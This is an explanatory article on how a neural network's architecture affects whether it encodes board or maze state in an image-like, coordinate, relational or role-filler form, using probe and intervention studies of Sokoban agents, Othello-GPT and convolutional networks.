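# How a Network's Architecture Shapes Whether It Encodes Grid and Board State Like a Map

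## What it means for a network to encode state like a map

A neural network is a program that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and passes on the total, usually after a small fixed adjustment. Researchers train such networks to play chess, Go and Othello, to find routes through mazes, and to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. In all these tasks, the right move depends on how things are arranged in space. The *task state* is the set of facts about the current situation that matter for the task, such as which piece is on which square or where the walls are.

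Some networks receive the task state as a grid of symbols. Others receive only a list of moves and have to reconstruct the board from it. In both cases, researchers can often recover the board from the numbers inside the network. It is harder to establish whether those numbers form a map, partly because "map" can mean several different arrangements, and partly because a network's design or input format can favour one of them before training begins. Such a preference for certain spatial solutions is called a *spatial inductive bias*.

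### Activations, probes and interventions

The *activations* of a network are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. A layer with 512 units produces 512 activations, which researchers treat as a vector, or a point in a space with 512 dimensions. A direction in that space gives each activation a weight, and so defines a weighted sum of the activations.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression model trained to read a fact from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activations, and labels each record with the true fact. The researcher trains the probe on some of these records and tests it on positions not used in training. Most probes in this field are linear. A linear classifier has one vector of weights for each possible answer. It scores each answer by taking the weighted sum of the activations, and it picks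 the answer with the highest score.

A flexible enough probe may compute the answer itself, in which case its success is evidence about the probe, not the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by training the same kind of linear probe on a Sokoban-playing agent's activations and on the raw board the agent sees. The probes predicted facts about the future, such as the side from which the agent would next step onto a given square. Predictions from the activations were far better than those from the raw board, so the agent must have done some of the computation behind these predictions.

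Even then, the network might carry the information without using it. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations, made to test whether the network uses what a probe reads. The simplest version adds the probe's weight vector to the activations at a chosen strength and checks whether the output changes as expected. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) intervened on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal Othello moves from the list of earlier moves. They altered the content of one square in the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

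### Four families of network

A *convolutional network* keeps its activations in grids called *channels*. Each channel has one value per position, and a layer commonly has dozens of channels. A layer computes each value from only a small patch around the same position in the layer below (*local connectivity*), and it uses the same learned weights at every position (*weight sharing*). Shifting the input therefore shifts the activations by the same amount (*translation equivariance*), except near the edges.

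A *transformer* works on a sequence of tokens, each of which can be a word, a move in a game or one square of a board. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. An operation called attention lets a token draw on other tokens at any distance. A signal called the *position encoding* marks where each token belongs, but the basic design doesn't specify which squares are neighbours.

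A *graph network* takes nodes and the edges between them as input. Each node has a vector, and in a step of *message passing* the network updates that vector using the vectors of the node's neighbours. Whoever prepares the input decides which nodes are neighbours. In a maze, for example, two cells could be neighbours if there is an open passage between them.

A *recurrent network* processes its input step by step and carries a hidden state from one step to the next. In the plain version, the hidden state is a single vector, and no part of it is assigned to a particular square. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a hybrid. It is recurrent, but each of its three recurrent layers keeps its memory in 32 channels of 8 by 8 values, the same height and width as the board.

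### One small maze in four formats

Take a maze of nine cells, with letters for names:

```
A  B  C
D  E  F
G  H  I
```

A wall fills the centre cell, E. The agent is at D and can step up, down, left or right between open cells. A network could represent these facts in at least four ways.

In an **image-like layout**, also called retinotopic, the units assigned to a square hold the information about that square. Two channels are enough here:

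```
wall       agent
0 0 0      0 0 0
0 1 0      1 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0
```

To learn what is at E, one looks at the middle value of each channel and ignores the other sixteen numbers.

In a **coordinate code**, a probe can read a cell's position from directions in activation space, wherever the units sit. Let x count columns from the left and y count rows from the top, so that D is (1, 2) and E is (2, 2). Choose four directions of length one at right angles to each other: *p* and *q* for the agent's column and row, *u* and *v* for the wall's. The whole state is then one vector:

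```
h = 1p + 2q + 2u + 2v
```

The dot product of *h* and *p*, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is 1, the agent's column. Each direction may spread over hundreds of units, so that no single unit represents the agent or any cell. A second wall would need two more directions, so this version suits a few moving objects better than a crowded board.

A **relational code** records which cells are connected or otherwise related, with no commitment to where they lie. For the maze it can be an edge list with a tag on one node:

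```
A-B, B-C, C-F, F-I, I-H, H-G, G-D, D-A     agent: D
```

An open 3-by-3 grid has twelve edges, and the wall removes the four that touch E. The remaining eight form a ring. The list of edges doesn't include directions such as left or up. If the letters were replaced with arbitrary names, nobody could tell from the list whether the agent was in a corner or halfway along a side, because every cell on the ring has exactly two neighbours.

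A **role-filler code** binds a vector for a square (the role) to a vector for its content (the filler). Lee and colleagues take the idea from Paul Smolensky's work of 1990 on tensor products. To bind two vectors, one multiplies every entry of the first by every entry of the second, which gives a small table of numbers, and the code for the whole maze is the sum of nine such tables:

```
S = r(A)f(empty)ᵀ + ... + r(D)f(agent)ᵀ + r(E)f(wall)ᵀ + ... + r(I)f(empty)ᵀ
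```

We look up a square by multiplying *S* by its role vector on one side and a filler vector on the other. If the role vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the filler vectors, then r(E)ᵀ S f(wall) is 1, and using f(empty) or f(agent) instead gives 0.

These formats overlap. If each role vector has a single 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere, and the fillers have the same form, then *S* is a table with nine rows and three columns. This is the image-like array with an extra channel for empty cells. If the role vectors are instead similar in proportion to how close their squares are on the board, the role-filler code contains a coordinate code for squares. *Map-like* covers both image-like layouts and coordinate codes, so the term is useful only to someone who knows which one the speaker means.

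### Why a successful probe leaves the format open

A linear probe would be able to detect whether the agent is in the left-hand column from any of the four formats, because each allows the test to be written as a weighted sum with a threshold. For the array, the sum adds the agent channel's values at A, D and G. For the coordinate code, it is the dot product of *h* with *p*, which is below 1.5 when the agent is in that column. The edge list first needs a numerical form, such as one number for each possible edge and one for each possible place of the tag, and the sum then adds the tag numbers for A, D and G. For the role-filler code, it adds three look-ups. The edge list has no left-hand column, however, so the researcher has in effect supplied the geometry by training the probe on labels that show which three nodes make one up.

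A probe's failure can also be misleading. A linear yes-or-no probe for "the wall is at E" cannot work from the wall's two coordinates, because the other eight cells surround E and no straight line separates it from all of them. A linear probe with nine possible answers, one for each cell, can find the wall from the same two coordinates.

Lee and colleagues provide a full-sized example. Their ordinary linear probe for Othello-GPT used 192 directions, one for each pairing of 64 squares with three contents (own piece, opponent's piece, empty), and was right 99% of the time. A probe in role-filler form also reached 99% on the same activations, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. They take the smaller probe's success as a sign that the 192 directions share an underlying structure. That may be so, but part of the saving comes from redundancy in the linear probe. Only the differences between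 a square's three scores affect the answer, so two directions per square would be enough, which would reduce the linear probe to 65,536 parameters. When Lee and colleagues converted a full-sized role-filler probe back into plain directions, the result lined up almost perfectly with the linear probes they had trained separately. Both descriptions are true of the same activations, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them.

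### Tests that separate the formats

Three kinds of evidence distinguish the formats better: where the information is located, how far apart the vectors for different cells are, and what changes under intervention. In the small maze, the formats differ as follows.

| Format | Where the content of E sits | Distance A to C against D to F | A telling edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-like layout | In the units assigned to E | No prediction | Move the agent's activation from D's units to A's units, and the agent is at A |
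| Coordinate code | In directions that may involve any unit | Equal | Add *q*, and the agent moves down one row from wherever it was |
| Relational code | In the links between E and other cells | D to F is larger | Add links D-E and E-F, and the route from D to F drops from four steps to two |
| Role-filler code | In a sum that may involve any unit | Depends on the role vectors | Swap the filler at E from wall to empty, and only E changes |

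Bush and colleagues ran a version of the location test. They guessed that each position in the agent's memory grid would correspond to one square of the Sokoban board. One set of probes received only the 32 activations at a square's own position, and another received the 288 activations in the 3-by-3 patch centered there. The larger patch barely improved the probes on the agent's activations, though it helped a good deal on the raw board. This is good evidence that the agent keeps information about a square at that square's position. But the memory grid had the board's height and width by design, so the result does not show that training produced the layout. Researchers could not run this test on a network with no grid in its design until they decided which units belong to which square.

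The distance test needs walls to distinguish a coordinate code from a relational one. In the plane, A and C are two cells apart, and so are D and F, but a wall makes the path from D to F four steps long, while the path from A to C is only two. If a network keeps a vector for each cell, a coordinate code should place the two pairs equally far apart, and a relational code should place D and F further from each other. Without the wall, both paths are two steps long, so both codes should place the pairs equally far apart. The test is therefore less informative on an open board such as Othello's, where squares joined by a short path are nearly always close in the plane too. If the role vectors are at right angles, every square is equally far from every other.

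Interventions are the most persuasive of the three, but even they may not favor one method over another. Lee and colleagues edited the network's encoding of the board on 1,000 held-out Othello positions, first by adding a linear probe's direction, and separately by swapping one filler in the role-filler form and translating the change back into activations. With either method, the network's predicted moves matched the altered board with almost no errors, even when several squares changed at once. They tried a range of strengths on every position, which probably makes both methods look better than they are. Similar results are to be expected because the two sets of directions agree closely.

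To tell the formats apart, researchers have to test an edit on cases they did not fit it to. If the network uses a coordinate code, the direction that moves the agent from D to G should also move it from C to F, even if the researchers found that direction without any examples of the agent at C. If the network instead uses a separate set of directions for each cell, there is no reason to expect the edit to carry over.

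### Physical and functional layout

Psychologists have argued over a similar question, whether mental images are like pictures. The usual starting point is Stephen Kosslyn's 1994 definition of a "depictive" representation, which Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, quotes at length before attacking it. Kosslyn defines it as a kind of picture in which each part corresponds to a part of the object and the spatial relations between the parts match. The space need not be physical. It can be like an array in a computer, which "specifies spatial relations purely functionally". In Kosslyn's computer model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two cells that appear side by side on the screen may be far apart in the memory chips. They count as adjacent only because the routines working on the array treat them that way.

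Pylyshyn thought this "functional space" explained nothing. He pointed out that a program can visit the cells of a matrix in any order. A model of imagery has to scan through the cells between two places only because the modeller added a rule requiring it, and the modeller could have added the same rule to a list of sentences.

Neural networks allow a partial reply because their wiring can be inspected. When a convolutional layer with a 3-by-3 patch computes its value at D, it uses the value at E, one column away, but not the value at F, two columns away. Adjacency here depends on which numbers the layer multiplies and adds, and the designer chose those. The order of units in memory has no meaning, because shuffling a layer's units and rearranging the connecting weights to match leaves the network's computation unchanged. Strictly, then, every layout in a network is functional in Kosslyn's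 sense. It is more useful to distinguish a layout that the wiring fixes in advance from one that exists only in how the trained weights use the activations.

Pylyshyn describes a sealed box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. The pulses are Morse code for English words, so the pattern comes from English spelling (i before e, except after c), not from the box's circuits, where an observer might look for the cause. The same box would produce other patterns if it carried other messages. Similarly, a board-like pattern in a network's activations could come from its architecture or from the games it trained on. The comparison is loose because training permanently changes a network's weights, while the messages leave Pylyshyn's box unchanged.

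In *Thinking with Maps*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2007) asked whether thought could take place in maps, against a tradition that assumes it must resemble language. *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (Camp, 2018) gives a more practical criterion, under which a representation's format depends on how users read and change it, what other representations the system can produce, and how altering one part affects the content of the whole. The information in a representation does not fix its format, because one enormously long sentence could give the colour of every pixel in a picture, and the physical marks do not fix it either. On a map, putting a marker somewhere always means that the thing is at that place. In a family tree, a shared node always means common ancestry, and the distance between names on the page means nothing. A coordinate code works like the map, and a relational code is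 closer to the tree. Camp limits her argument to maps on paper and the like, so applying it to activations goes beyond what she claims, but her criterion points to the same evidence as the interventions do.

A convolutional network's wiring favours an image-like layout even before training, so one question is whether training on a spatial task adds anything to the layout that weight sharing produces. A transformer that reads moves or connections as tokens has no grid in its wiring and often none in its input, so a second question is whether it learns a relational code or still learns coordinates.

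## Which properties of convolution produce an image-like layout

A convolutional layer computes every value in its output by the same rule. For a row of cells and a kernel (the small set of shared weights) that covers three of them, the rule is:

```
y(i) = g( b + w(-1)·x(i-1) + w(0)·x(i) + w(1)·x(i+1) )
```

Here x(i) is the input at cell i, y(i) is the output at that cell, b is a learned constant, and g is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. On a board, the sum runs over a 3-by-3 patch and every channel of the layer below. A layer with 32 input channels and 32 output channels therefore has 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 such weights, regardless of board size.

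Now shift the whole input s cells to the right and call the result x'. The new output y' follows in three lines:

```
y'(i) = g( b + Σ w(a)·x'(i + a) )
      = g( b + Σ w(a)·x(i - s + a) )
      = y(i - s)
```

So the output also shifts by s cells, which is called translation equivariance. The last line holds because w and b are the same at every position i. This weight sharing is all the proof requires, so the result holds even for a kernel as wide as the board. A stack of these layers is also equivariant, because each layer passes a shifted input to the next. Equivariance fails at the ends of the row, where i − 1 or i + 1 refers to a cell that doesn't exist.

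Take a corridor of five cells in which one channel marks the agent, at cell 2. Set w(−1) to 1 and the other weights and b to 0, and count anything beyond the ends as 0. Each layer then copies every value one cell to the right:

```
input      0 1 0 0 0
layer 1    0 0 1 0 0
layer 2    0 0 0 1 0
layer 3    0 0 0 0 1
layer 4    0 0 0 0 0
```

If the agent starts at cell 3 instead, the activity is one cell further right in every row until layer 3, where it has moved off the end. But equivariance does little to determine where the activity appears relative to the agent. When the agent is at cell 2, layer 3 looks like a clean picture of an agent at cell 5. To distinguish the two kinds of position, we can call a position in a grid of activations a *site* and a position on the board a *square*.

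### What each ingredient guarantees

A convolutional network for a board game combines several design choices that people tend to lump together.

**Weight sharing** makes the code the same at every site, apart from border effects. If a direction in the 32 activations at one site means that a box will leave the square to the left, it means the same at every other site, so one probe can serve the whole board. Bush and colleagues relied on this to read the Sokoban agent's plans with a probe of 160 weights, one for each combination of activation and possible answer (32 × 5). Separate probes for the 64 squares would have needed 10,240 weights.

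**Local connectivity** limits how far information can travel in one layer. With a 3-by-3 kernel the limit is one square in any direction, including diagonally. (In graph terms, the layer performs message passing between neighbouring squares, with separate weights for each direction.)

**A preserved grid size** gives each square its own site. Networks for photographs often shrink the grid, either by computing outputs only at every second position or by pooling, which replaces each small patch with its average or maximum. An 8-by-8 board then becomes a 4-by-4 grid in which each site stands for four squares, and exact equivariance holds only for shifts by an even number of squares.

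Global pooling goes further and reduces each channel to a single number, leaving no sites. Some networks copy that number back to every site. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a Sokoban agent that does this and found channels in which the agent's next move appears at every square. Even a network built mostly from convolutions can therefore hold some facts in a form that isn't image-like.

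**Skip connections** carry earlier values past a layer. The simplest kind adds the layer's input to its output at each site, so information stays at the same site unless the layer cancels it. The Sokoban agent has a looser version, in which the encoded board re-enters every recurrent layer through a 3-by-3 kernel that can shift it by one square.

**Padding** surrounds the grid with zeros so that the layer can apply its kernel at the edge squares. Without it, each 3-by-3 layer would trim a row or column from every side, shrinking an 8-by-8 board to 2-by-2 after three layers. However, the added zeros also make equivariance only approximate.

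### Four designs compared

Sharing and locality are independent choices, so there are four combinations. The fourth column counts the weights that link one 8-by-8 channel to another.

| Design | Shared weights? | Local? | Weights per pair of channels | What follows for the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Yes | Yes | 9 | The same at every site, with information near its source in early layers |
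| Locally connected, without sharing | No | Yes | 576 | Information near its source in early layers, but possibly a different code at each site |
| Transformer with one token per square | Yes | No | No fixed set, because attention computes the mixing from the tokens | The same processing for every token, with no built-in preference for neighbours |
| Fully connected | No | No | 4,096 | No site belongs to any square |

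The last row holds because a layer's units can be shuffled along with their weights without changing the network's output. A fully connected network with one hidden layer computes h = g(*W*x + b) and outputs *V*h. Let *P* be a matrix that shuffles the hidden units. If we replace *W* with *PW*, b with *P*b and *V* with *VP*ᵀ, the hidden vector becomes *P*h and the output is unchanged, since *VP*ᵀ*P*h = *V*h. With 64 hidden units there are 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, such arrangements, and training from random weights does not favor any of them. If the units printed in order as an 8-by-8 square looked like the board, it would be a coincidence.

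The channels of a convolutional layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as the weights are reordered to match, so their numbering has no meaning. The spatial positions can't be scrambled this way, because that would require a different kernel at each position, and the layer uses the same kernel at all of them.

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, measured what the two properties are worth on photographs. The starting points were a deep network with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single layer, both followed by two fully connected layers. Neyshabur then built a version of each without weight sharing, and another without sharing or locality. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after 4,000 passes through the training data:

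| | Convolutional | Local, without sharing | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 89.8% | 86.1% | 63.6% |
| Shallow | 87.1% | 85.9% | 78.6% |

Removing weight sharing lowers accuracy by one to four points, and removing locality as well lowers it by another seven to 22. On a set of house-number photographs, the shallow network without sharing did slightly better than the convolutional one, 94.0% to 93.4%. Neyshabur concludes that the main benefit of convolution comes from local connections. Accuracy doesn't show where a network keeps its information, and the comparison doesn't include a network with sharing but no locality. Still, it suggests that sharing, which lets one probe serve every square, isn't the property that matters most for performance.

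### Constant offsets

If h(i) is an equivariant code, then so is k(i) = h(i − 3), the same code stored three sites to the right, because shifting the input by s shifts both codes by s. Weight sharing therefore rules out an arbitrary scrambling of the squares but permits a constant offset, as in layer 3 of the corridor.

Trained networks use offsets. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the channels of their Sokoban agent, many didn't line up with the level. To measure the misalignment, they fitted each channel with a linear regression on features such as the positions of boxes and the agent's future moves. They repeated the fit with the features shifted by up to two squares in each direction and kept the shift with the smallest error. Only 25 of the 96 channels had an offset of zero. Nearly all the others were offset one square up, one square left or both, and the largest offset was two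 up and one left. The agent's information about a single square is therefore spread over several neighbouring sites, each of which also holds information about other squares.

Only one of the 71 misaligned channels points down, and none points right. The likely reason is the encoder, which has two layers with 4-by-4 kernels. A kernel with an even width has no central cell, so each layer has to be offset to one side. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has only 3-by-3 kernels, and a probe on a square's own site did almost as well as one on the whole 3-by-3 patch. The two agents also differ in input and training time, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but kernel width may determine whether a layout is strictly image-like or only image-like after a correction.

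### When the kernels span the board

Local connectivity constrains a single layer, but the constraint weakens with depth. After L layers of 3-by-3 kernels, a site can depend on squares up to L away, a patch 2L + 1 squares wide called its *receptive field*. The receptive field covers an entire 8-by-8 board for the central sites after four layers and for every site after seven. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied applies its three recurrent layers three times for each move. These nine steps are just enough for information to cross its 10-by-10 grid from edge to edge, and the agent's memory carries over to the next move.

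From that depth on, a site could in principle hold the whole board. Return to the corridor, with boxes at cells 2 and 5, and let each layer add the original input at a cell to one tenth of the previous value from the cell on its right:

```
input             0        1       0      0     1
after 4 layers    0.1001   1.001   0.01   0.1   1
```

The digits at cell 1 now encode the entire corridor, even though every layer was local, shared its weights, preserved the grid and received the input again at each cell. A practical network would not pack digits this way, but one with many channels could do something similar by copying the contents of distant squares into spare channels.

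The near-tie between Bush and colleagues' two probes therefore partly reflects what the agent learned. By the last layer, the architecture allowed the agent to spread each fact over neighbouring sites, but it mostly didn't. One plausible reason is that moving information uses up layers and channels, and what happens next on a Sokoban square depends on the squares beside it.

### How padding gives away position

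By the equivariance proof, a convolutional network shouldn't be able to tell one part of a uniform board from another. But the zeros outside the board can act as a landmark. Give the corridor a second channel that holds 1 everywhere, and apply the same copy-to-the-right kernel:

```
input             1 1 1 1 1
layer 1           0 1 1 1 1
layer 2           0 0 1 1 1
layer 3           0 0 0 1 1
layer 4           0 0 0 0 1
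sum of layers     0 1 2 3 4
```

The zero padding at the left end reaches one cell further into the row with each layer. If spare channels store the intermediate rows, a later layer can add them up so that each cell holds its column number, counted from 0.

One more layer turns this into a coordinate code. At each site, the layer multiplies the agent channel by 4, adds the column number, subtracts 4, and replaces negative results with zero. If the agent is at cell 4, whose column number is 3, the output is 0 0 0 3 0. Global max pooling then keeps only the 3, which gives the agent's column but is no longer tied to any site.

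In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), a network with one convolutional layer and global maximum pooling learned to classify where in an image a patch lay, without any errors. This works because a suitable filter's response falls outside the image for some patch locations and inside it for others. In the corridor, the copy-to-the-right kernel followed by a maximum gives 0 if the agent is at cell 5 and 1 otherwise. Deep networks often have receptive fields several times the size of the image, so the effect reaches well into the interior of the image. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains that position can survive global pooling because the network encodes it in which channels are active.

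Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained to classify photographs, a task that doesn't require it. They froze two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained one small convolutional layer to turn the activations into a map that gets steadily brighter from left to right. The rank correlation between the output and the correct map was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. When the small layer received the photographs directly, the correlation was only 0.01. With plain white images, the frozen networks gave 0.87 and 0.99, so the position signal can't depend on what is in the picture.

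To test whether padding was the source, they removed it from VGG16, and the correlation on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Some of that drop may reflect damage to the network, because its weights were trained with padding. The remaining 0.38 might come from the photographs, whose main subject is often near the centre. A cleaner test used the small layer alone, without a pretrained network. Its correlation rose from 0.01 without padding to 0.27 with one ring of zeros around the image and 0.40 with two. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) take the stronger view in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that a network without padding can't encode position at all.

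The signal also grows with depth, as expected if it starts at the border and moves inwards. The correlation was 0.10 using only the first of VGG16's five blocks of layers and 0.66 using only the last. The last block has more channels than the first, but this isn't the full explanation, because it also did better than the fourth, which has the same number. The correlation also rose with the size of the read-out's kernel, from 0.54 at 1-by-1 to 0.74 at 3-by-3 and 0.83 at 7-by-7. Information about position therefore appears to be spread over neighbouring sites in this network, unlike the plans in the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues.

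Training affects how much of this information the network keeps. The correlation was 0.98 when Islam, Jia and Bruce started from a VGG16 trained to label every pixel of an image, a task in which location matters. For board games, the zeros may matter less, because the input can already contain the border. The outer squares of the Sokoban levels are always walls, and the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied receives an extra channel that marks the edge.

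### Local structure without a built-in grid

Convolution builds in locality and a grid. Neyshabur tried to get a shallow fully connected network to learn local connections from data instead. Ordinary training gave dense weights, although the weights for nearby pixels were similar. Neyshabur then changed the training so that each update pushed all weights towards zero by a small fixed amount and set any weight that fell below a threshold to exactly zero.

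With this method the same network reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, up from 78.6% and close to the 85.9% of the locally connected version. The surviving weights of the first-layer units were thinly scattered over a small neighbourhood of the image. Nothing in the procedure indicates which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way leaves the accuracy unchanged, which isn't true of a convolutional network. The locality must therefore come from the photographs, in which nearby pixels carry related information, and from the pressure to use few weights. The method doesn't produce weight sharing, which Neyshabur left for later work.

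Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, needed no such pressure, but they designed the data. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to tell fine random blotches from coarse ones in artificial 28-by-28 images. They made each image by drawing a smooth random pattern and passing each pixel through a function that flattens high and low values, which gives the blotches sharp edges. The network was right more than 98% of the time. About half of its hidden units ended up with large weights in only one small region of the image, while the weights of the rest formed waves across the whole image.

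They measured the concentration of a unit's weights with the inverse participation ratio:

```
IPR = Σ w(i)⁴ / ( Σ w(i)² )²
```

The ratio is 1 if only one weight is non-zero, and 1/784 if all 784 weights have the same size. It rose during training for the localised units and stayed near zero for the others.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the network on images drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which kept the correlations between pairs of pixels but removed the sharp edges. The network did almost as well on the task, but none of its units became local. Pairwise correlations that depend only on distance favour weights made of a few long waves, because such waves are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix. In a simplified model with one hidden unit, the weights contracted to a single spot only when the equations included correlations among four pixels that pairwise correlations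 can't explain.

The local units together covered the whole image, and in a one-dimensional version of the task their weights closely resembled the filters that a convolutional network learned. So this network acquired both locality and an approximate form of weight sharing, but its units were not arranged in a grid. Their order is arbitrary, so Ingrosso and Goldt had to sort them by the centre of their receptive fields to show how they covered the image. A researcher has to work out each local unit's position in the image from its receptive field, whereas in a convolutional layer the wiring fixes that position before training.

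How far this extends to boards is uncertain. The artificial images have the same statistics everywhere, and the covering was clearest with ten million of them. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks do not develop such structure on their own in ordinary image classification. A Sokoban level does have sharp edges, since a square either holds a wall or doesn't. A chess position is much less uniform, because pawns never stand on the first or last rank and the king usually stays near the edge until late in the game. Repeating one filter across the board would therefore be less useful to a fully connected network trained on chess.

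## Plans and goals inside convolutional agents for Sokoban and mazes

Both Sokoban agents in the previous section use a design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC agents learn by *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning that rewards alone shape their weights and they have no built-in simulator of the game for trying out moves. Yet they solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before their first move, as one would expect of a player who needs time to plan. Any plan must be somewhere in the activations, but convolution alone doesn't determine where.

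### How a DRC agent computes a move

A long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent unit in which *gates*, numbers that multiply other numbers, control what stays in memory. A ConvLSTM keeps its memory in channels instead of a single vector and computes the gates by convolution. The main type of agent here is DRC(3,3), named for its three layers and the three passes through them before every move. One pass is a *tick*. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues took apart in 2025, each layer computes the following at each tick:

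```
i = tanh(K1)    j = σ(K2)    f = σ(K3)    o = tanh(K4)
c = f · c_old + i · j
h = o · tanh(c)
```

K1 to K4 are sums of 3-by-3 convolutions, each with its own weights, over the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and the layer's own output from the previous tick. The bottom layer receives the top layer's last output in place of output from below. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. The multiplications happen separately for each channel at each site. The layer's memory is c, and its output is h. Since o can be negative, it can turn a positive memory into a negative output, which matters when a path hits a wall.

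After the third tick, a fully connected layer of 256 units takes the top layer's whole grid as input, and the network scores the possible moves. Both c and h carry over to the next move, but most of the useful memory seems to be in h. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced c with its average value at the start of each move, the solve rate fell by about 21%, but the agent could not solve any level when they did the same to h.

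Each layer also receives the mean and maximum of its own channels over the whole board. In the agent that Bush and colleagues trained, the recurrent core transforms these summaries using separate weights for each position on the board. Because this part of the core doesn't share weights, it could in principle send a different signal to each position.

That agent plays on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Its input has seven channels, one for each thing a square can hold, such as a wall or a box on a target. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 0.01 for every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

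### Two facts about every square

Because the rules of Sokoban are local, Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan might consist of facts about single squares, and they chose two such facts. *Agent approach direction* records whether the agent will step onto the square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. *Box push direction* records whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, the direction of the next push. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Neither fact is visible on the board, so the researchers could label a position only after the agent had played the level to the end.

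They trained the probes on about 107,000 positions and tested them on about 26,000 others. A probe on a 3-by-3 patch has 1,440 weights, nine times as many as a probe on one site. Because the agent never visits most squares again, a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. They therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five answers.

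| Fact and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one site | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one site | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3-by-3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

A one-square probe on the raw board is almost certain to fail, because a square can hold only seven things and the probe must give the same answer for every square with the same contents. It never correctly identified a case of up, down or left. The raw board is therefore a weak baseline. An untrained copy of the agent would be a stronger one, since even random filters mix information from neighbouring squares. But Bush and colleagues probed the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, and the scores rose over that period, so at least some of the information about future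 moves comes from training.

They call the gain from the wider patch minimal. That is fair for layer 2, where the patch adds 0.01 to 0.03, and in comparison with the raw board, where it adds about 0.25. For box pushes in layers 1 and 3, however, it closes about half the remaining gap to a perfect score. Some of that gain would appear even if each site held information only about its own square. Planned pushes form connected paths, so a push to the right on one square is evidence about the next square along.

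How well probes do also depends on which facts they predict. Bush and colleagues tried the reverse pair, the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction from which a box arrives. One-site probes did moderately worse on the agent's exits and slightly worse on the boxes' arrivals. This fits the rules of Sokoban, where the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

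### The assumed match between sites and squares

Bush and colleagues assumed that sites matched squares before they trained any probe. They acknowledge this, and the assumption was sensible for a convolutional agent, but it limits what we can learn from the probes.

A good score at the matching site shows that the information is present there but doesn't rule out that it is elsewhere too. A more direct test would read each square's future from sites at every possible displacement and check that the score is highest at zero displacement. The wider probes partly test this. If the best site were one square to the left, the 3-by-3 probe would do far better than the one-site probe, but Bush and colleagues found only small gains from widening the probe, even to 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 patches. None of these probes would detect a second copy of the plan stored farther away or in a more global form.

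Bush and colleagues also trained probes with 10,240 weights each on the whole memory grid to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes beat probes on the raw board by only a modest margin, and the researchers conclude that the agent doesn't store its plan as a numbered list of moves. The result is evidence against such a list, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. It doesn't show whether a whole-grid probe could recover the two square-level facts if the matching site were removed from its input.

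Interventions give better evidence about location. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal, 200 for the agent's path and 200 for a box's path. They added the probe's vector for "never" at sites along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

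Depending on the layer, the probe vectors succeeded in 90% to 99% of the agent-route levels and 56% to 81% of the box-route levels. Random vectors of similar length worked in about 30% of the agent-route levels, though their success rates differed by more than 30 percentage points. Disturbing the short route is evidently sometimes enough to divert the agent. The probe vectors, added at the sites given by the assumed match, still did much better. The agent therefore uses information at those sites, though it may also store information elsewhere.

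### A network without recurrence, and another game

To test whether the layout depends on something peculiar to the DRC, such as its gates or memory, Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet, a plain stack of convolutional blocks with skip connections, on the same task. It has 24 blocks of 32 channels, with no recurrence or pooling. One-site probes again did well. Their scores rose until about layer 10 for box pushes and about layer 16 for the agent's movements, and both later declined. This order suggests that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent should walk, using successive layers as the DRC uses repeated ticks.

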